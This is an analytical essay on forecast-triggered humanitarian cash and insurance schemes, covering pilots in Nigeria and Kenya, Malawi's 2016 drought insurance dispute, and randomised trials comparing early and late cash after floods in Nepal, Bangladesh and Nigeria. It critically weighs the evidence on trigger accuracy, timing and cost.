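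GiveDirectly began its 2024 pilot in May by using Google's historical flood data, wealth indicators and local advice to choose where to work. It chose Ibaji, where peak floods cut the roads and turn each community into an island. It analysed 41 wards and picked six, which contained 53 communities. All six wards were poor and appeared in the national social registry, and floods had affected more than 1 per cent of each ward's people in the previous five years.

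People enrolled by dialling a short code and entering their age, location, identity and bank details. About 38,000 did so in two weeks, but 18,000 of them gave a location in the six wards. Call-centre staff reached 15,000 of those 18,000 and asked questions that a local person could answer, such as the name of a clan leader. Around 5,000 passed. Field staff then checked those 5,000 in person, along with the 3,000 the call centre hadn't reached, and confirmed 4,600. GiveDirectly estimates that enrolling people by phone saved at least 80,000 dollars on field staff, and that a conventional team would have needed a year. The method leaves out people without phones, who the charity acknowledges are probably the poorest.

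The trigger was a forecast that water would cover 20 per cent of a community's area. Google's Flood Hub supplied the river forecasts, and hydrologists at JBA Global Resilience turned them into maps of the land that was expected to flood. Staff checked the forecasts every day against residents' reports of the water level.

Between 29 August and 6 October, GiveDirectly paid 105 dollars each to 3,250 people. The flood peaked on 21 October. The charity had paused payments in two wards to sort out identity problems, and about 1,400 more people got their money on 24 October, three days after the peak. GiveDirectly's summary of the pilot counts all 4,600 as paid before the peak, but by its own dates about 30 per cent were paid after it.

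The early payments went out between 15 and 53 days before the flood peaked on 21 October. Google's forecasts cover only about the next seven days, so the ones that released this money can't have predicted the peak. They presumably predicted smaller rises earlier in the season. The extra time may have helped recipients, who used the cash to build bamboo rafts, store food and move children and elderly relatives to higher ground. But it also means the trigger's accuracy should be judged against the day when water covered a fifth of each community, rather than against the peak, and GiveDirectly doesn't give those dates.

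GiveDirectly also points out that all 53 communities flooded, and treats this as proof that it targeted accurately. It is some evidence that the charity chose the right area, but very little evidence about the forecast. If a village floods nine years out of ten, an alarm on a random date before the flood season will be followed by a flood 90 per cent of the time. When every community floods, a useless model scores as well as a perfect one unless someone also checks the timing. The 53 communities are also close together, so their flooding is more like one result than 53. A test of the forecast would have to include years or communities without floods. Even testing the targeting would require knowing how many of the other 35 wards flooded.

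GiveDirectly reports that the share of recipient households with savings rose from 7 to 56 per cent, median weekly income rose from 4,500 to 10,000 naira, and the share facing food shortages fell from 97 to 7 per cent. It compared the same group before and after the payments, with no similar group that got nothing or got the money later. If the first survey took place in the hungry months and the second after people had food to eat and sell again, much of the change would have happened anyway. Inflation would also raise incomes in naira without making anyone better off.

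Recipients also got a second payment of 210 dollars after the water receded. At GiveDirectly's exchange rate, the two payments together equal about two years of the median recipient's income, so they very likely helped. It is harder to tell whether the first 105 dollars did more good in September than it would have done in November. The 1,400 people whom GiveDirectly paid late could serve as a rough comparison, although they came from wards with unusual identity problems. A trial in north-east Nigeria had a proper comparison group, and *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience* reports that early cash produced no significant short-term gain in household consumption over cash sent after the flood.

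### Adamawa: seven million dollars on one river forecast

The Benue carries water from Cameroon's Lagdo dam into Nigeria, entering at Wuroboki in Adamawa State, according to HEDA Resource Centre's *2026 Flood Guide for Adamawa State* (2026). A government-chaired team designed a flood trigger for the river with OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data, according to *From Pilot to Policy* (Katch, 2026). The UN's emergency relief coordinator endorsed the plan on 11 August 2025, and the forecast met the trigger on 7 or 8 September, depending on the account.

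WFP's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025) reports that GloFAS had forecast a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres a second at Wuroboki within five days. Nigeria's hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed the forecast, according to Anticipation Hub's *The UN and partners deliver anticipatory actions ahead of floods in Nigeria* (2025). The plan also drew on Google's Flood Hub, according to Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria’s National After-Activation Review* (2025), but WFP mentions only GloFAS when it explains what released the money. The activation therefore does little to settle the dispute over Google's accuracy.

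WFP also writes that the plan specifies a trigger 14 to 20 days before the expected flooding, but doesn't explain how this fits with a five-day forecast. The planners may have wanted 14 to 20 days of warning and got only five, but this is a guess. The difference matters for judging the plan. If cash takes three days to arrive, a five-day forecast leaves families two days to use it before the flood, while a less certain 14-day forecast leaves them 11.

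The trigger released 5 million dollars from CERF and 2 million from the Nigeria Humanitarian Fund, more than half of it for cash. WFP paid each household about 208,000 naira (some 135 dollars), meant to cover the basic needs of six people. Many households were larger than that, since WFP (2025) counts 75,800 people in about 8,800 households, or eight to nine per household on average.

Other WFP counts of the people it paid range from 73,370 to 77,272, and the Anticipation Hub gives over 83,500. All the agencies together gave cash to more than 140,000 people. The Anticipation Hub puts the number who got any kind of assistance at about 350,000, while Katch gives 400,000, which may include people who received only a warning. The Anticipation Hub also reports that WFP had delivered its cash within 72 hours of the trigger, but WFP reports in its monthly brief only that it had launched the assistance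 by then.

Government officials, aid workers and others reviewed the activation at a workshop in Adamawa that November. OCHA's *Nigeria*, the workshop report, concludes that the aid came before the flood, which then "occurred as predicted". Many participants came from the organisations that had planned or delivered the response. OCHA and WFP's *From Triggers to Outcomes* (2026) documents the same review and describes the activation as the first large-scale one under Nigeria's national flood framework.

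Reports of flooding in mid-September don't confirm that the flood came as predicted. The forecast was for a high flow in the Benue by about 13 September, so checking it requires river measurements from Wuroboki around that date. FEWS NET, quoted in ReliefWeb's *Nigeria* (2025), reported that flash floods hit 13 communities in Yola North and Yola South in mid-September. Both areas were in the plan, and the timing roughly matched the forecast. But heavy local rain can cause a flash flood while a large river is still below its threshold. On 3 October, GDACS (2025), a disaster alert system, was still passing on warnings of a growing flood risk along the Benue because the Lagdo reservoir was nearly full. The river may have had more than one peak, but its main flood doesn't seem to have passed by then.

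The base rate of flooding is also high. According to HumAngle's *Floods Push Families from Their Homes in the Benue River Valley*, floods have hit Adamawa every year since 2022, with the worst damage along the Benue. Anyone who predicted a flood at some point in the season would have been right every time, so forecasters show skill by getting the week and the severity right.

The number of people paid also looks large compared with the number flooded. In October, WFP estimated that floods had affected around 64,600 people in the whole north-east, but more than 140,000 had received cash in Adamawa alone. Even if everyone affected had received cash, fewer than half of the recipients would have been flooded by then. The official count was probably incomplete, and some families may have avoided harm by using the cash to move in time. Still, if aid reaches two households for every one that floods,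 the forecast must be twice as certain to justify it.

Many flooded places got nothing under the plan, which covered four local government areas while floods affected 112 across the region. WFP also had no contingency money or food stocks left if the flooding got worse. A fund that covers one stretch of river has to leave most places out, so the forecast wasn't at fault for the omission. But anyone who judges the scheme only by the people it reached will overlook the places it left out.

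The workshop's priorities were an early review of the framework, triggers with several stages, a shared method of choosing recipients, and supplies in place before the season, which suggests that participants thought the plan was weak in these areas. Agencies had only four weeks between the plan's endorsement and its activation. For later years, they proposed to finish buying and positioning supplies by May.

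In October 2025, without waiting for a stricter test, the government extended its plan nationwide and pledged a further 113 million dollars to support 800,000 people. Inna Audu, an adviser to the vice-president, told Katch that the pledge was "our answer to what we witnessed" in Adamawa. That single activation helped to bring about a commitment 16 times as large as the 7 million dollars it had released, although its lead time was unclear and the flood may not have been the one predicted.

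### Turkana: the cost of a trigger that stays silent

Under a six-month International Rescue Committee plan in Turkana, Kenya, households would be paid if government forecasts of drought or flood met a set threshold. Eight staff assessed needs, registered 1,300 households and monitored the forecasts, but the threshold was never met and nobody was paid. The plan cost roughly 112,000 dollars, or 86 dollars per registered household, which is nearly two-thirds of what WFP gave each household in Adamawa.

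Labeille and Kirby ask whether this was a waste or a reasonable premium for the option to act. The answer depends partly on whether it was correct not to trigger aid. An unmet trigger shows only what was forecast, and people can go hungry even when it isn't met, so it doesn't establish their claim that the disaster "never came". Confirming that would require checking the households themselves. The charity already has a list of 1,300, so it could call a random sample and ask how often they skipped meals, how many animals they lost or sold in distress, and how far they had to go for water. Local food prices and clinic records of child malnutrition would also help. If the results looked like a normal year, not triggering aid was correct, but if they looked like a past drought year, the trigger missed a crisis.

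Turkana has droughts that such a check could detect. *Seven children, one mother and no food left* (Avram, 2026) describes families there queuing for cash in May 2026 after months of hunger. The Standard's *Mothers, babies battle starvation as Turkana drought crisis worsens* quotes a local nutrition official who put the area at the "alert" stage and feared an emergency within a month. These reports would count against the trigger only if the drought fell within the plan's six months and affected the registered households.

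Even if a trigger rightly releases no money for six months, that is weak evidence that it works, because a badly set trigger that could never be met would also have released none. Analysts could test the trigger on 20 or 30 years of past data to see whether it would have released money in the years that people in Turkana remember as the worst.

If the plan lasts, the charity could reuse the list and procedures in a second year and spend much less than the initial 86 dollars per household. If each activation does 30 dollars more good per household than the same aid would do after the disaster, three activations would repay the set-up cost, ignoring maintenance costs. But a trigger that is met about once every five years would take about 15 years to produce three activations, and a list of households in a region of mobile herders would be out of date long before then. Set-up costs therefore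 have to be much lower, or shared with other programmes that need the same list.

Most of the budget in other plans has also gone to readiness. In 2022, the Red Cross approved 220,000 Swiss francs for a flood plan in Nigeria, including 206,573 for stocking supplies and yearly preparations (IFRC, 2025). This money isn't necessarily lost if no flood comes, because tarpaulins and buckets keep for some time, but somebody has to store them and replace what spoils.

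Money that a fund only sets aside is a much smaller cost. Burkina Faso's drought plan, which dates from March 2022, had 15 million dollars of CERF money behind it and had not activated by December 2025. In Fiji, CERF set aside 2.4 million dollars for a cyclone plan that also went unused. UN agencies spent their own money on simulations and training there, but CERF kept the larger sums. Katch, writing for OCHA, argues that such plans are useful even if they never activate. Officials in Burkina Faso saw the drought plan and asked for a similar one for floods, which activated in September 2025. This benefit is real but hard to price, and OCHA has an interest in estimating it generously because it promotes these plans.

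### Malawi: the wrong kind of maize

In 2015 Malawi's government bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency with its own insurance company. *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a critical report for the charity ActionAid, describes the terms. Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million. It would receive a payout if the insurer's model estimated that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people, at a response cost of over $58.58 million. The payout would be a share of the cost above that level, up to $30 million.

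The model, Africa RiskView, uses satellite estimates of rainfall to calculate whether a chosen crop got enough water over its growing period. Where it didn't, the model estimates how many people the shortfall affected, using fixed data on how vulnerable they are. It then converts that number into a cost, without anyone counting hungry people or measuring the harvest.

After the rains failed badly in the 2015–16 season, Malawi's president declared an emergency in April 2016. In May, a national committee that included UN agencies estimated that 6.5 million of the country's about 17 million people would need food aid. The insurer's model estimated that the drought had affected 20,594 people, and Malawi got no payout. The model placed those people in two central districts, while field assessments found the worst hunger in the south.

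The main error was that Malawi's version of the model assumed farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature. Many had switched to varieties that take 90 days, as African Risk Capacity (2016) found when it surveyed households with researchers from a university in Lilongwe. Reeves puts the share of the faster maize at 60 per cent. If little rain falls in the first 90 days after planting but plenty falls in the next 40, the slower maize can still use the late rain, but the faster maize has already matured. In such a season, the model counts rain that comes too late for the maize most farmers planted.

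Correcting one assumption, about maize, raised the model's estimate almost a hundredfold, from 20,594 people to about 2 million. On 14 November 2016, African Risk Capacity announced that it had amended the policy and would pay about 8.1 million dollars. Malawi received the money in January 2017. Under the original schedule, it should have arrived in May 2016 so that food distribution could begin by August.

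African Risk Capacity maintains that its model worked as designed and only the input was wrong. It also found that the satellite rainfall data agreed with Malawi's rain gauges. If so, better weather data would not have helped. According to Reeves, the insurer suggested in an interim analysis that the error arose because the people who set up the model had concentrated on matching past droughts. Any back-test carries this danger, since a model can reproduce 20 years of history and still fail the next season because farmers have changed what they grow.

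The insurer described the corrected result as "a reasonable representation of the situation on the ground", though it was still less than a third of the 6.5 million people assessed as in need. The two figures measure different things. Floods and drought had already damaged the 2015 harvest, the national grain reserve was almost empty, and maize prices were more than 60 per cent above their three-year average for the season. All of this made people hungrier, but none of it was in the model. Reeves regards these gaps as faults in the model. An insurer could reply that it had sold cover against drought, not high prices, but a government that buys such a policy to feed people needs to know in advance how much hunger the policy won't cover.

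Researchers can look for this kind of weakness before anyone signs a policy by changing one input at a time and seeing how much the result changes. GFDRR, a disaster-risk programme managed by the World Bank, describes such a test of the same model, including for maize in Malawi (GFDRR, 2017). The work began in November 2016, when the payout dispute was nearly over.

Accounts differ on who decided on the correction and how. A senior Malawian official told ActionAid that staff at the insurer, African Risk Capacity, refused to review the decision and that the government had to appeal to the insurer's board. In September 2016 the finance minister told a newspaper that the insurer had agreed to pay $4 million, which suggests bargaining. African Risk Capacity told ActionAid that the two sides had not negotiated, only agreed to change the crop, but it confirmed that it had no set process for reviewing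 a payout decision. VOA reported that it also rejected ActionAid's findings.

Malawi estimated the total cost of its response at 395 million dollars, so the payout covered about 2 per cent, or 1.25 dollars for each person in need. The insurer's spokesperson told Climate Home News that the money went to cash transfers and to refilling the grain reserve (*G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds*). Malawi did not renew its policy for the following season but later returned to the scheme. *Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity Payment Process* (Charlot and Mwamlima, 2024) examined a payout for the 2021–22 season.

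An earlier scheme in Malawi failed because it relied on average conditions across the country. The government bought drought cover for four years. There were droughts in that time, but enough rain always fell elsewhere to keep the average above the threshold, so the scheme never paid out. The Kogi trigger avoids this problem because it is applied to each community separately, but it needs a much more detailed forecast.

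### Who paid for the mistakes

| Plan | What the trigger did | Main error | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kogi, 2022 | Could release money only after major flooding | Too few people enrolled and no means of paying early | People who went through the flood without the money |
| Kogi, 2024 | Released money in time for most | Identity checks delayed payment to about 1,400 people | Those 1,400 people |
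| Adamawa, 2025 | Released 7 million dollars | Unclear: probably many recipients who were not flooded, and many flooded people outside the plan | Donors, and flooded people elsewhere |
| Turkana | Stayed silent | Unknown: either a correct silence or a miss | The charity and its donors; households too, if it was a miss |
| Malawi, 2015–16 | Refused a payout | A miss, caused by the wrong crop | People short of food, and the government |

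The clearly established errors came from late enrolment, identity checks and an outdated assumption about maize, and had little to do with predicting the weather. The forecasts may also have had errors, but nobody has published the local water levels and dates needed to check them in Kogi and Adamawa.

If an agency pays and no flood comes, the loss shows up in its accounts and a donor may ask about it. If a trigger fails to pay when a crisis does come, the agency or insurer keeps the money and households bear the loss. African Risk Capacity kept Malawi's premium either way, and a miss would have harmed only its reputation. A miss can also be mistaken for a year without a crisis if no one outside the scheme counts hungry people. Malawi could contest the decision because a national committee had assessed 6.5 million people as in need. The 1,300 households in Turkana would have had no such figure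 to cite.

Reeves recommends a separate fund for cases where the model has clearly missed a crisis, with a set process for reviewing the decision. Insurers reasonably object to reopening payouts, because they can't price a policy that the buyer can renegotiate after a bad season. Germany, one of African Risk Capacity's main backers, insisted in early November 2016 that the Malawi case must not set a precedent. A separate fund would partly avoid the problem, because the insurance contract wouldn't change. Its managers would still need to agree beforehand which survey could overrule the model, by how much the two must differ, and how many weeks the decision can take. Malawi's review was still going on six months after the assessment that should have prompted it.

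## Randomised trials of sending cash earlier

To test whether cash does more good when it arrives early, researchers compare two groups who get the same amount at different times. Assigning people at random is the surest way to make the groups similar. Researchers have done this around three floods, in Nepal and north-east Nigeria in 2022 and in Bangladesh in 2024. In Nepal and Bangladesh, early recipients ate or coped somewhat better for a few weeks, until the others got their money. After that, there was little detectable difference between the groups.

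### Nepal: cash soon after the flood

WFP and the World Bank ran the trials in Nepal and Bangladesh together, and *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of both. The Nepal trial covered 140 villages in the Karnali river basin, where WFP had registered 2,983 poor households. Once the forecast met the trigger, a random draw put 70 villages in an early group and 70 in a later one. Two early villages dropped out because of tension around an election. Every household was due the same single payment of 15,000 rupees (about 117 dollars), enough to cover 80 per cent of a basic month's food. Assigning whole villages instead of single households probably reduced sharing between the two groups, because people in the area often share food during floods.

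In the full evaluation, *Impact evaluation of Anticipatory Action in Nepal*, Dunsch, Adusumalli and colleagues (2025) report that the forecast met the trigger on 8 October 2022, when GloFAS gave a 73 per cent chance of a one-in-two-year flood. The river peaked the next day. These dates don't support the statement in WFP's short summary, *Impact of Anticipatory Action for Floods in Nepal* (2025), that the trigger came three days before severe flooding. Payments didn't begin until 11 October because the trigger fell during Nepal's main festival, when banks close. Half of the early group had the money by 14 October, and more than 90 per cent had it within two weeks of the peak. The later group got it in late November.

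Nobody in the trial received cash before the river peaked, so the trial mainly measures the value of a fast response rather than of aid before the event. Christian, Dunsch and Heirman (2022) had planned to start the early payments one to three days before the peak, according to the trial's registration, *Impact Evaluation of the Pilot Forecast-based Financing in Nepal*. They had also planned a third group, to be paid within two weeks after the flood, but dropped it because only one of two river basins met its trigger. The early group was eventually paid on roughly the schedule planned for the dropped group. An agency could probably get the same result without a forecast by registering households beforehand and paying them within days of seeing the flood.

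Interviewers visited in early November, before the later group received its cash, and again in January and May. The table shows how the early group differed from the later one, with 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. The food consumption score runs from 0 to 112. The coping index rises when households skip meals or borrow food more often. The last two rows are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ from one another.

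| Early group compared with later group | November, later group unpaid | January, both paid | May, both paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food consumption score | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.6) | +0.4 (−1.7 to 2.5) |
| Households with an acceptable score, percentage points | +8.3 (3.4 to 13.2) | −0.9 (−6.2 to 4.4) | +1.4 (−3.5 to 6.3) |
| Coping index (lower is better) | −1.0 (−2.1 to 0.1) | +0.2 (−0.4 to 0.9) | Not measured |
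| Anxiety and depression (lower is better) | −0.10 (−0.23 to 0.04) | −0.06 (−0.19 to 0.08) | +0.02 (−0.10 to 0.14) |
| Life satisfaction | +0.15 (−0.01 to 0.32) | +0.08 (−0.08 to 0.25) | +0.01 (−0.12 to 0.14) |

In November, early recipients had a clear but modest gain in their food score, equal to about 6 per cent of the later group's average. Meat contributed most to the gain, with early recipients eating it on about 1.6 days a week instead of 1.3. Estimates for coping and mental health also favoured the early group, though the range for each just includes zero. Two publications report different coping effects from the same survey. Dunsch and colleagues report that 19 per cent fewer households resorted to less preferred food and 25 per cent fewer borrowed food. WFP's *Using Impact Evaluations to Optimise WFP's Anticipatory Action Programmes* gives 13 and 14 per cent.

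In January, 47 per cent of households in Nepal that received cash early reported severe damage to crops in the field, compared with 56 per cent of those that received it later. Preparation can't explain the difference, because the river peaked before anyone received cash. Some early recipients may have used the money to salvage their rice, or chance may have put more of the worst-hit farms in the later group. If it was chance, part of the early group's food gain in November came from a milder flood. Other signs of flooding, such as the depth of water in houses, were fairly similar in the two groups, so a milder flood probably explains only a small part of the gain.

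Christian and colleagues conclude that paying early produced an overall gain and didn't just move the benefit forward, because the early group was ahead in November and no worse off afterwards. The Nepal data fit that conclusion but don't establish it. The January range is wide enough that the later group could have been ahead by nearly as much as it had been behind in November. The January interviews were also about six weeks after the later payment, so the researchers could have missed a short-lived boost. Later recipients spent about 12 dollars more on house repairs in the month before the January survey, which may be a sign of delayed spending. Early recipients may have made their repairs already. In November, 14 per cent of them said they had used the cash to repair their homes, but they weren't asked how much they had spent.

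Early payment made no measurable difference to farming, wages or business profits overall. Among the households most flooded according to satellite images, early recipients spent 44 per cent more on seeds and other farm inputs and harvested crops worth 103 dollars more. WFP's summary describes these effects as significant, while Dunsch and colleagues call them suggestive. The more cautious wording is right, because searching subgroups after finding no overall effect will sometimes produce an apparent effect by chance.

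### Bangladesh: cash two days before the peak

In Bangladesh, the early money did arrive before the flood peak. The trial took place during the July 2024 activation on the Jamuna, for which CERF released its money within 16 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned 300 villages to three groups of 100. Each household was due 5,000 taka (about 41 dollars) by mobile phone, or 39 per cent of the cost of a month's basic food. Payments to the early group began on 4 July, two days before the river peaked. The second group was paid in early August and the third on 6 September.

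Two days is enough to buy food or hire a boat, but the river was already rising, so even this trial can't show what a family could do with money and a week's warning. Its main advantage over the Nepal trial is the third group, which still hadn't received any money in mid-August. The researchers could compare the early group with this third group to check whether the July payment was still helping.

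| Early group compared with | Second group in July, unpaid | Second group in August, just paid | Third group in August, unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food consumption score | +0.5 (−0.8 to 1.9) | +1.2 (−0.3 to 2.6) | +2.2 (0.8 to 3.6) |
| Coping index (lower is better) | −1.3 (−2.4 to −0.2) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.7) | −1.0 (−2.1 to 0.1) |
| Anxiety and depression (lower is better) | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.01) | +0.04 (−0.06 to 0.15) | −0.04 (−0.15 to 0.07) |
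| Life satisfaction | +0.20 (0.07 to 0.32) | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.07) | +0.01 (−0.08 to 0.10) |

In July, early recipients coped better and were more satisfied with their lives, but their food consumption score was not clearly higher. They had borrowed about 9 dollars less than the second group and saved about 3 dollars more. These differences add up to more than a quarter of the payment, which may help explain why the effect on food was small.

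The August results are better evidence for an overall gain than anything from Nepal. Interviewers reached people about two weeks after the second group's payment, when any boost from it should have been near its peak, and the second group still hadn't overtaken the first. Six weeks after a payment worth less than two weeks' food, early recipients were also eating better than people who had received nothing, though the effect on mental health had gone.

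The sources disagree on when the second round of interviews took place. The paper gives mid-August, but the catalogue entry for the data, *Forecast Based Anticipatory Action Impact Evaluation 2024* (Christian, 2025), gives 23 July to 15 August. On the catalogue's dates, some people in the second group would have answered before their money came, which would make it less surprising that they hadn't overtaken the early group. The paper's date fits the design better, and the catalogue entry may be wrong.

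By late September, all three groups had received their money and few differences between them remained. WFP nevertheless says the benefits in Bangladesh lasted "up to 8 weeks to 3 months, depending on the outcome". The longer figure probably rests on the coping index, on which the early group was still 0.9 points better than the second group. But the early group was no better than the third group, which was paid last. The second group was doing slightly worse than both, perhaps by chance, so the 0.9-point gap is weak evidence that any benefit lasted three months.

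Chance differences of this kind also affected the July results. Neither the second nor the third group had received anything by then, so they should have looked the same, but the second group was 0.11 standard deviations less satisfied with life. The early group's gain in life satisfaction falls from 0.20 to 0.14 when that group is compared with the third group.

### North-east Nigeria: one survey in December

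The International Rescue Committee's trial in Adamawa State used much larger payments and a much longer gap between the early and late payments. Its report, *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023), says the charity and its research partners randomly divided 1,450 households in six farming communities into two groups of 725. The early group received 195,000 naira, about 400 dollars, on 27 and 28 July 2022, when river levels and forecasts showed a high risk of flooding. The other group received the same amount on 7 November, after the flood. Both groups received warnings. Of the three trials, this one comes closest to testing the effect of giving people money in time to prepare.

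Early recipients were more likely to prepare by harvesting early, storing food or leaving before the water came. According to the International Rescue Committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*, 57 per cent of them also invested in livestock and farm equipment, compared with 44 per cent of later recipients. That is a large difference for groups of this size, but by the December survey early recipients had had more than four months to spend the money and later recipients only about one. Some later recipients may have invested after the survey. Another survey a few months later could have shown whether the difference lasted.

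The trial found no difference between the two groups in food security, other household spending or well-being. In both groups, about 94 per cent of households had acceptable food consumption in December, compared with between 35 and 37 per cent in April and May. This rise doesn't show how much the cash helped, because December comes after the harvest. GiveDirectly's before-and-after figures from Kogi have the same weakness, but this trial also shows that families who received the money later were eating as well by December as those who received it earlier.

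The December survey couldn't measure how people ate during the flood, when only one group had received the 400 dollars. In Nepal and Bangladesh, most of the benefit appeared in that period, and it had largely faded a few weeks after everyone had been paid. The Nigerian result is what one would expect if the same thing happened there. It therefore isn't good evidence that early cash failed to reduce hunger, though *Anticipatory cash transfers for climate resilience*, the working paper on the trial, is easy to read that way.

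The International Rescue Committee also reports that early recipients were less likely to cut meals, borrow food or sell assets. But on a combined measure of coping with food shortages, 59 per cent of early recipients were in the best category in December, compared with 64 per cent of later ones. Without the size and range of each effect, it is hard to judge how well the evidence supports the claim about coping.

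Long-lasting floods and blocked roads also delayed the later payment by about two months, making the gap between payments longer than intended. The trial therefore compares early payment with an unusually slow response, though perhaps a realistic one. After the 2019 floods in Bangladesh, cash from CERF took 100 days to arrive. The later groups in the Nepal and Bangladesh trials waited only one to two months, which is faster than WFP usually manages, so those trials may understate the benefit of early payment over normal practice.

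### The UN's 2020 payments in Bangladesh

Before these trials, the most cited evidence came from the UN's first large activation on the Jamuna. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) studied the 4,500-taka payments WFP sent to 23,434 households in July 2020. More than half the households got the money on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the main gauge. Satellite images showed the flood peaked later in many villages, so on average the money came seven days before the local peak. This timing makes it a better example of anticipatory action than the Nepal trial.

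The study's comparison group is a weakness because the researchers couldn't assign payments at random in an emergency. WFP paid only people on its lists who had a working bKash account, so Pople and colleagues compared 6,803 of those households with 2,235 from the same lists whose accounts were missing, blocked or out of use. They interviewed people by phone 10 to 12 weeks after the payments.

| Outcome | Comparison households | Difference in households that WFP chose to pay |
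|---|---|---|
| Children ate at least three meals the day before | 80% | +4 percentage points |
| Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | 2.0 | +0.4 |
| Took any action to prepare | 53% | +6 percentage points |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | +4 percentage points |

In a smaller survey that December, 29 per cent of comparison households recalled an adult going a whole day without food during the flood. Households that WFP had paid were 62 per cent less likely to report this. If accurate, this result matters more than any of the food scores, but it depends on people's memory of July five months later.

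People with a working account may differ from people without one in ways that also affect how they get through a flood, such as being better organised or having relatives who send them money. The paid households were slightly better educated, and without a survey from before the flood, it is unclear whether they were already better off. Pople and colleagues make a reasonable case that the differences were small, since accounts often lapse for trivial reasons and the two groups used phones and digital money about equally. Among people with no schooling, the effects on food and life satisfaction were similar, but the effects on preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically significant.

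WFP paid some households on 30 July, after the water had peaked in many villages, so this money should have done less to protect animals and belongings than payments made on 14 July. Yet the reduction in asset losses was at least as large for the households paid later. The estimates are too imprecise to prove much, and the flood lasted for weeks, so the later payments may still have saved some animals. But the same pattern would appear if households with working accounts would have lost less even without the cash.

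Even a perfect version of this study wouldn't show the value of paying early, because the comparison households got no cash from the scheme. Families with money usually eat better than families without it, so a trial must compare early payment with the same amount paid later to separate the effect of the timing from the effect of the cash.

### Reviews of early aid

Reviews of the wider evidence are more positive than the trials alone justify. Anticipation Hub's *Building the evidence for anticipatory action* summarises two reviews from 2025, one by WFP and one by the Start Network, a group of aid charities. WFP's review covers 16 quantitative studies and finds consistent gains in food consumption and coping. *WFP's evidence base on Anticipatory Action 2015-2024* describes early aid as a "temporary buffer" for food security, which fits the results from Nepal and Bangladesh well.

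A study counts as evidence for acting early only if it compares early help with later help. Dunsch and colleagues found that most earlier work on the subject relied on theoretical models or lessons from agencies' own experience. Two frequently cited studies, of floods in Bangladesh and a harsh winter in Mongolia, had small samples and poorly matched comparison groups. Christian and colleagues know of no other study that compares early and late cash after a flood at several points in time, but they cite a drought study in Niger that reports similar benefits from early payments.

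The reviews also report that early aid often brings 1.5 to 2 times the return of aid given after a disaster. The Anticipation Hub cautions that the studies calculate these returns in very different ways. The Nepal evaluation can't support the figure because it collected no data on how the costs of the two approaches differed. For the Nigerian pilot, Anticipation Hub's *Livelihoods cost effectiveness brief* (2023) suggests only that early cash "may be more cost-effective".

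### What happens to the gain when forecasts are wrong

All three trials compare early with late cash in places that flooded, so their results leave out false alarms, missed floods and the cost of unused plans. In 2022 WFP was ready to pay up to 26,000 households in two Nepalese river basins. The eastern basin didn't meet its trigger, but registering households there still cost money.

The trials also remove one of the main advantages of waiting, seeing where it flooded before choosing whom to pay. WFP or the International Rescue Committee chose both groups in advance, so late recipients were no more likely to have been flooded than early ones. In Nepal, water entered only about half of the houses. Christian and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't measure the trade-off between paying early and seeing where it flooded first.

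Suppose a plan covers 1,000 households like those in Nepal. When a flood comes, paying quickly raises the number with acceptable food consumption in the following weeks by about 83. If a third of activations are false alarms, and the cash makes no difference to this measure without a flood, the average gain per activation falls to 55 households, with a range of 23 to 88. If the cash did half as much good without a flood, the average would be 69. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, because no trial has followed people who got early cash and then had no flood.

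These averages leave out the cost of the extra payments. Over three activations, the plan makes 3,000 payments, 1,000 of them in a false alarm. An agency that waits to see the flood makes none in a false alarm, so with the same budget it could help 1,500 households after each real flood:

| Payments over three activations | Pay on the forecast | Pay weeks after the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Early, to people in a flood | 2,000 | 0 |
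| Late, to people in a flood | 0 | 3,000 |
| To people with no flood | 1,000 | 0 |

The choice depends on whether paying 2,000 households sooner does more good than moving 1,000 payments from places without a flood to places with one. If getting the money early is worth an extra 20 dollars to each flooded household, paying early adds 40,000 dollars of benefit. Paying on the forecast is then better only if each payment would do less than 40 dollars more good in a flooded place than in a dry one. The cost-loss rule needs dollar values for both the benefit of paying early and the benefit of reaching flooded places. The trials provide evidence only on the benefit of paying early, which they measure by meals and mood rather than in dollars.

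The ranges in the trials also understate the uncertainty for an agency planning its next activation. The thousands of households that took part lived through only three floods, one in each country. Christian and colleagues regard the similar results in Nepal and Bangladesh as strong evidence that the effects would hold elsewhere, but two floods in South Asia, with the same agency paying, are a fairly narrow basis for that conclusion. Early cash might be much less useful in a flood that closed the markets for a month, or much more useful if families could stock up first.

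An agency could avoid most false alarms by registering people in advance and paying them within days of an observed flood, much as WFP did in Nepal. But families would lose the chance to buy food or move their animals before the water arrives. None of the three trials measured how much that chance helps, because none compared cash a few days before a flood with cash a few days after it. In Nepal, the researchers had planned a group that would have allowed this comparison, but they dropped it.

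## How aid workers and donors interpret forecasts

The households in the randomised trials got cash early because agencies had already agreed to act on a forecast, but often nobody acts. The Climate Centre's *Anticipatory action closes the gap between "we knew" and "we acted"* (2025) quotes Jagan Chapagain, who heads the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), as telling a conference in December 2025 that "most of the deadliest disasters were forecast, yet people still suffered."

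Most of the evidence on why aid is delayed comes from interviews with people who produce forecasts or are supposed to use them. These people can explain delays that accuracy scores don't reveal. But interviews can't show how often each cause delays aid, and people may find it easier to blame other parts of the system than their own.

### Warnings without a plan

By late 2021, Somalia had had two poor rainy seasons, a third was failing in much of the country, and forecasters expected the next to be dry as well. The UN and the World Bank had chosen Somalia as the first trial of a new approach to anticipatory action, so agencies there had more information and had done more planning than in most countries. Yet in December decision-makers were still unsure whether it was time to act, according to Lentz and Maxwell (2022), in *How do information problems constrain anticipating, mitigating, and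 responding to crises?* About 40 million dollars had gone to anticipatory action that year, or 4 per cent of Somalia's humanitarian plan. That was several times the worldwide share, but still a small sum for a drought that became so deadly.

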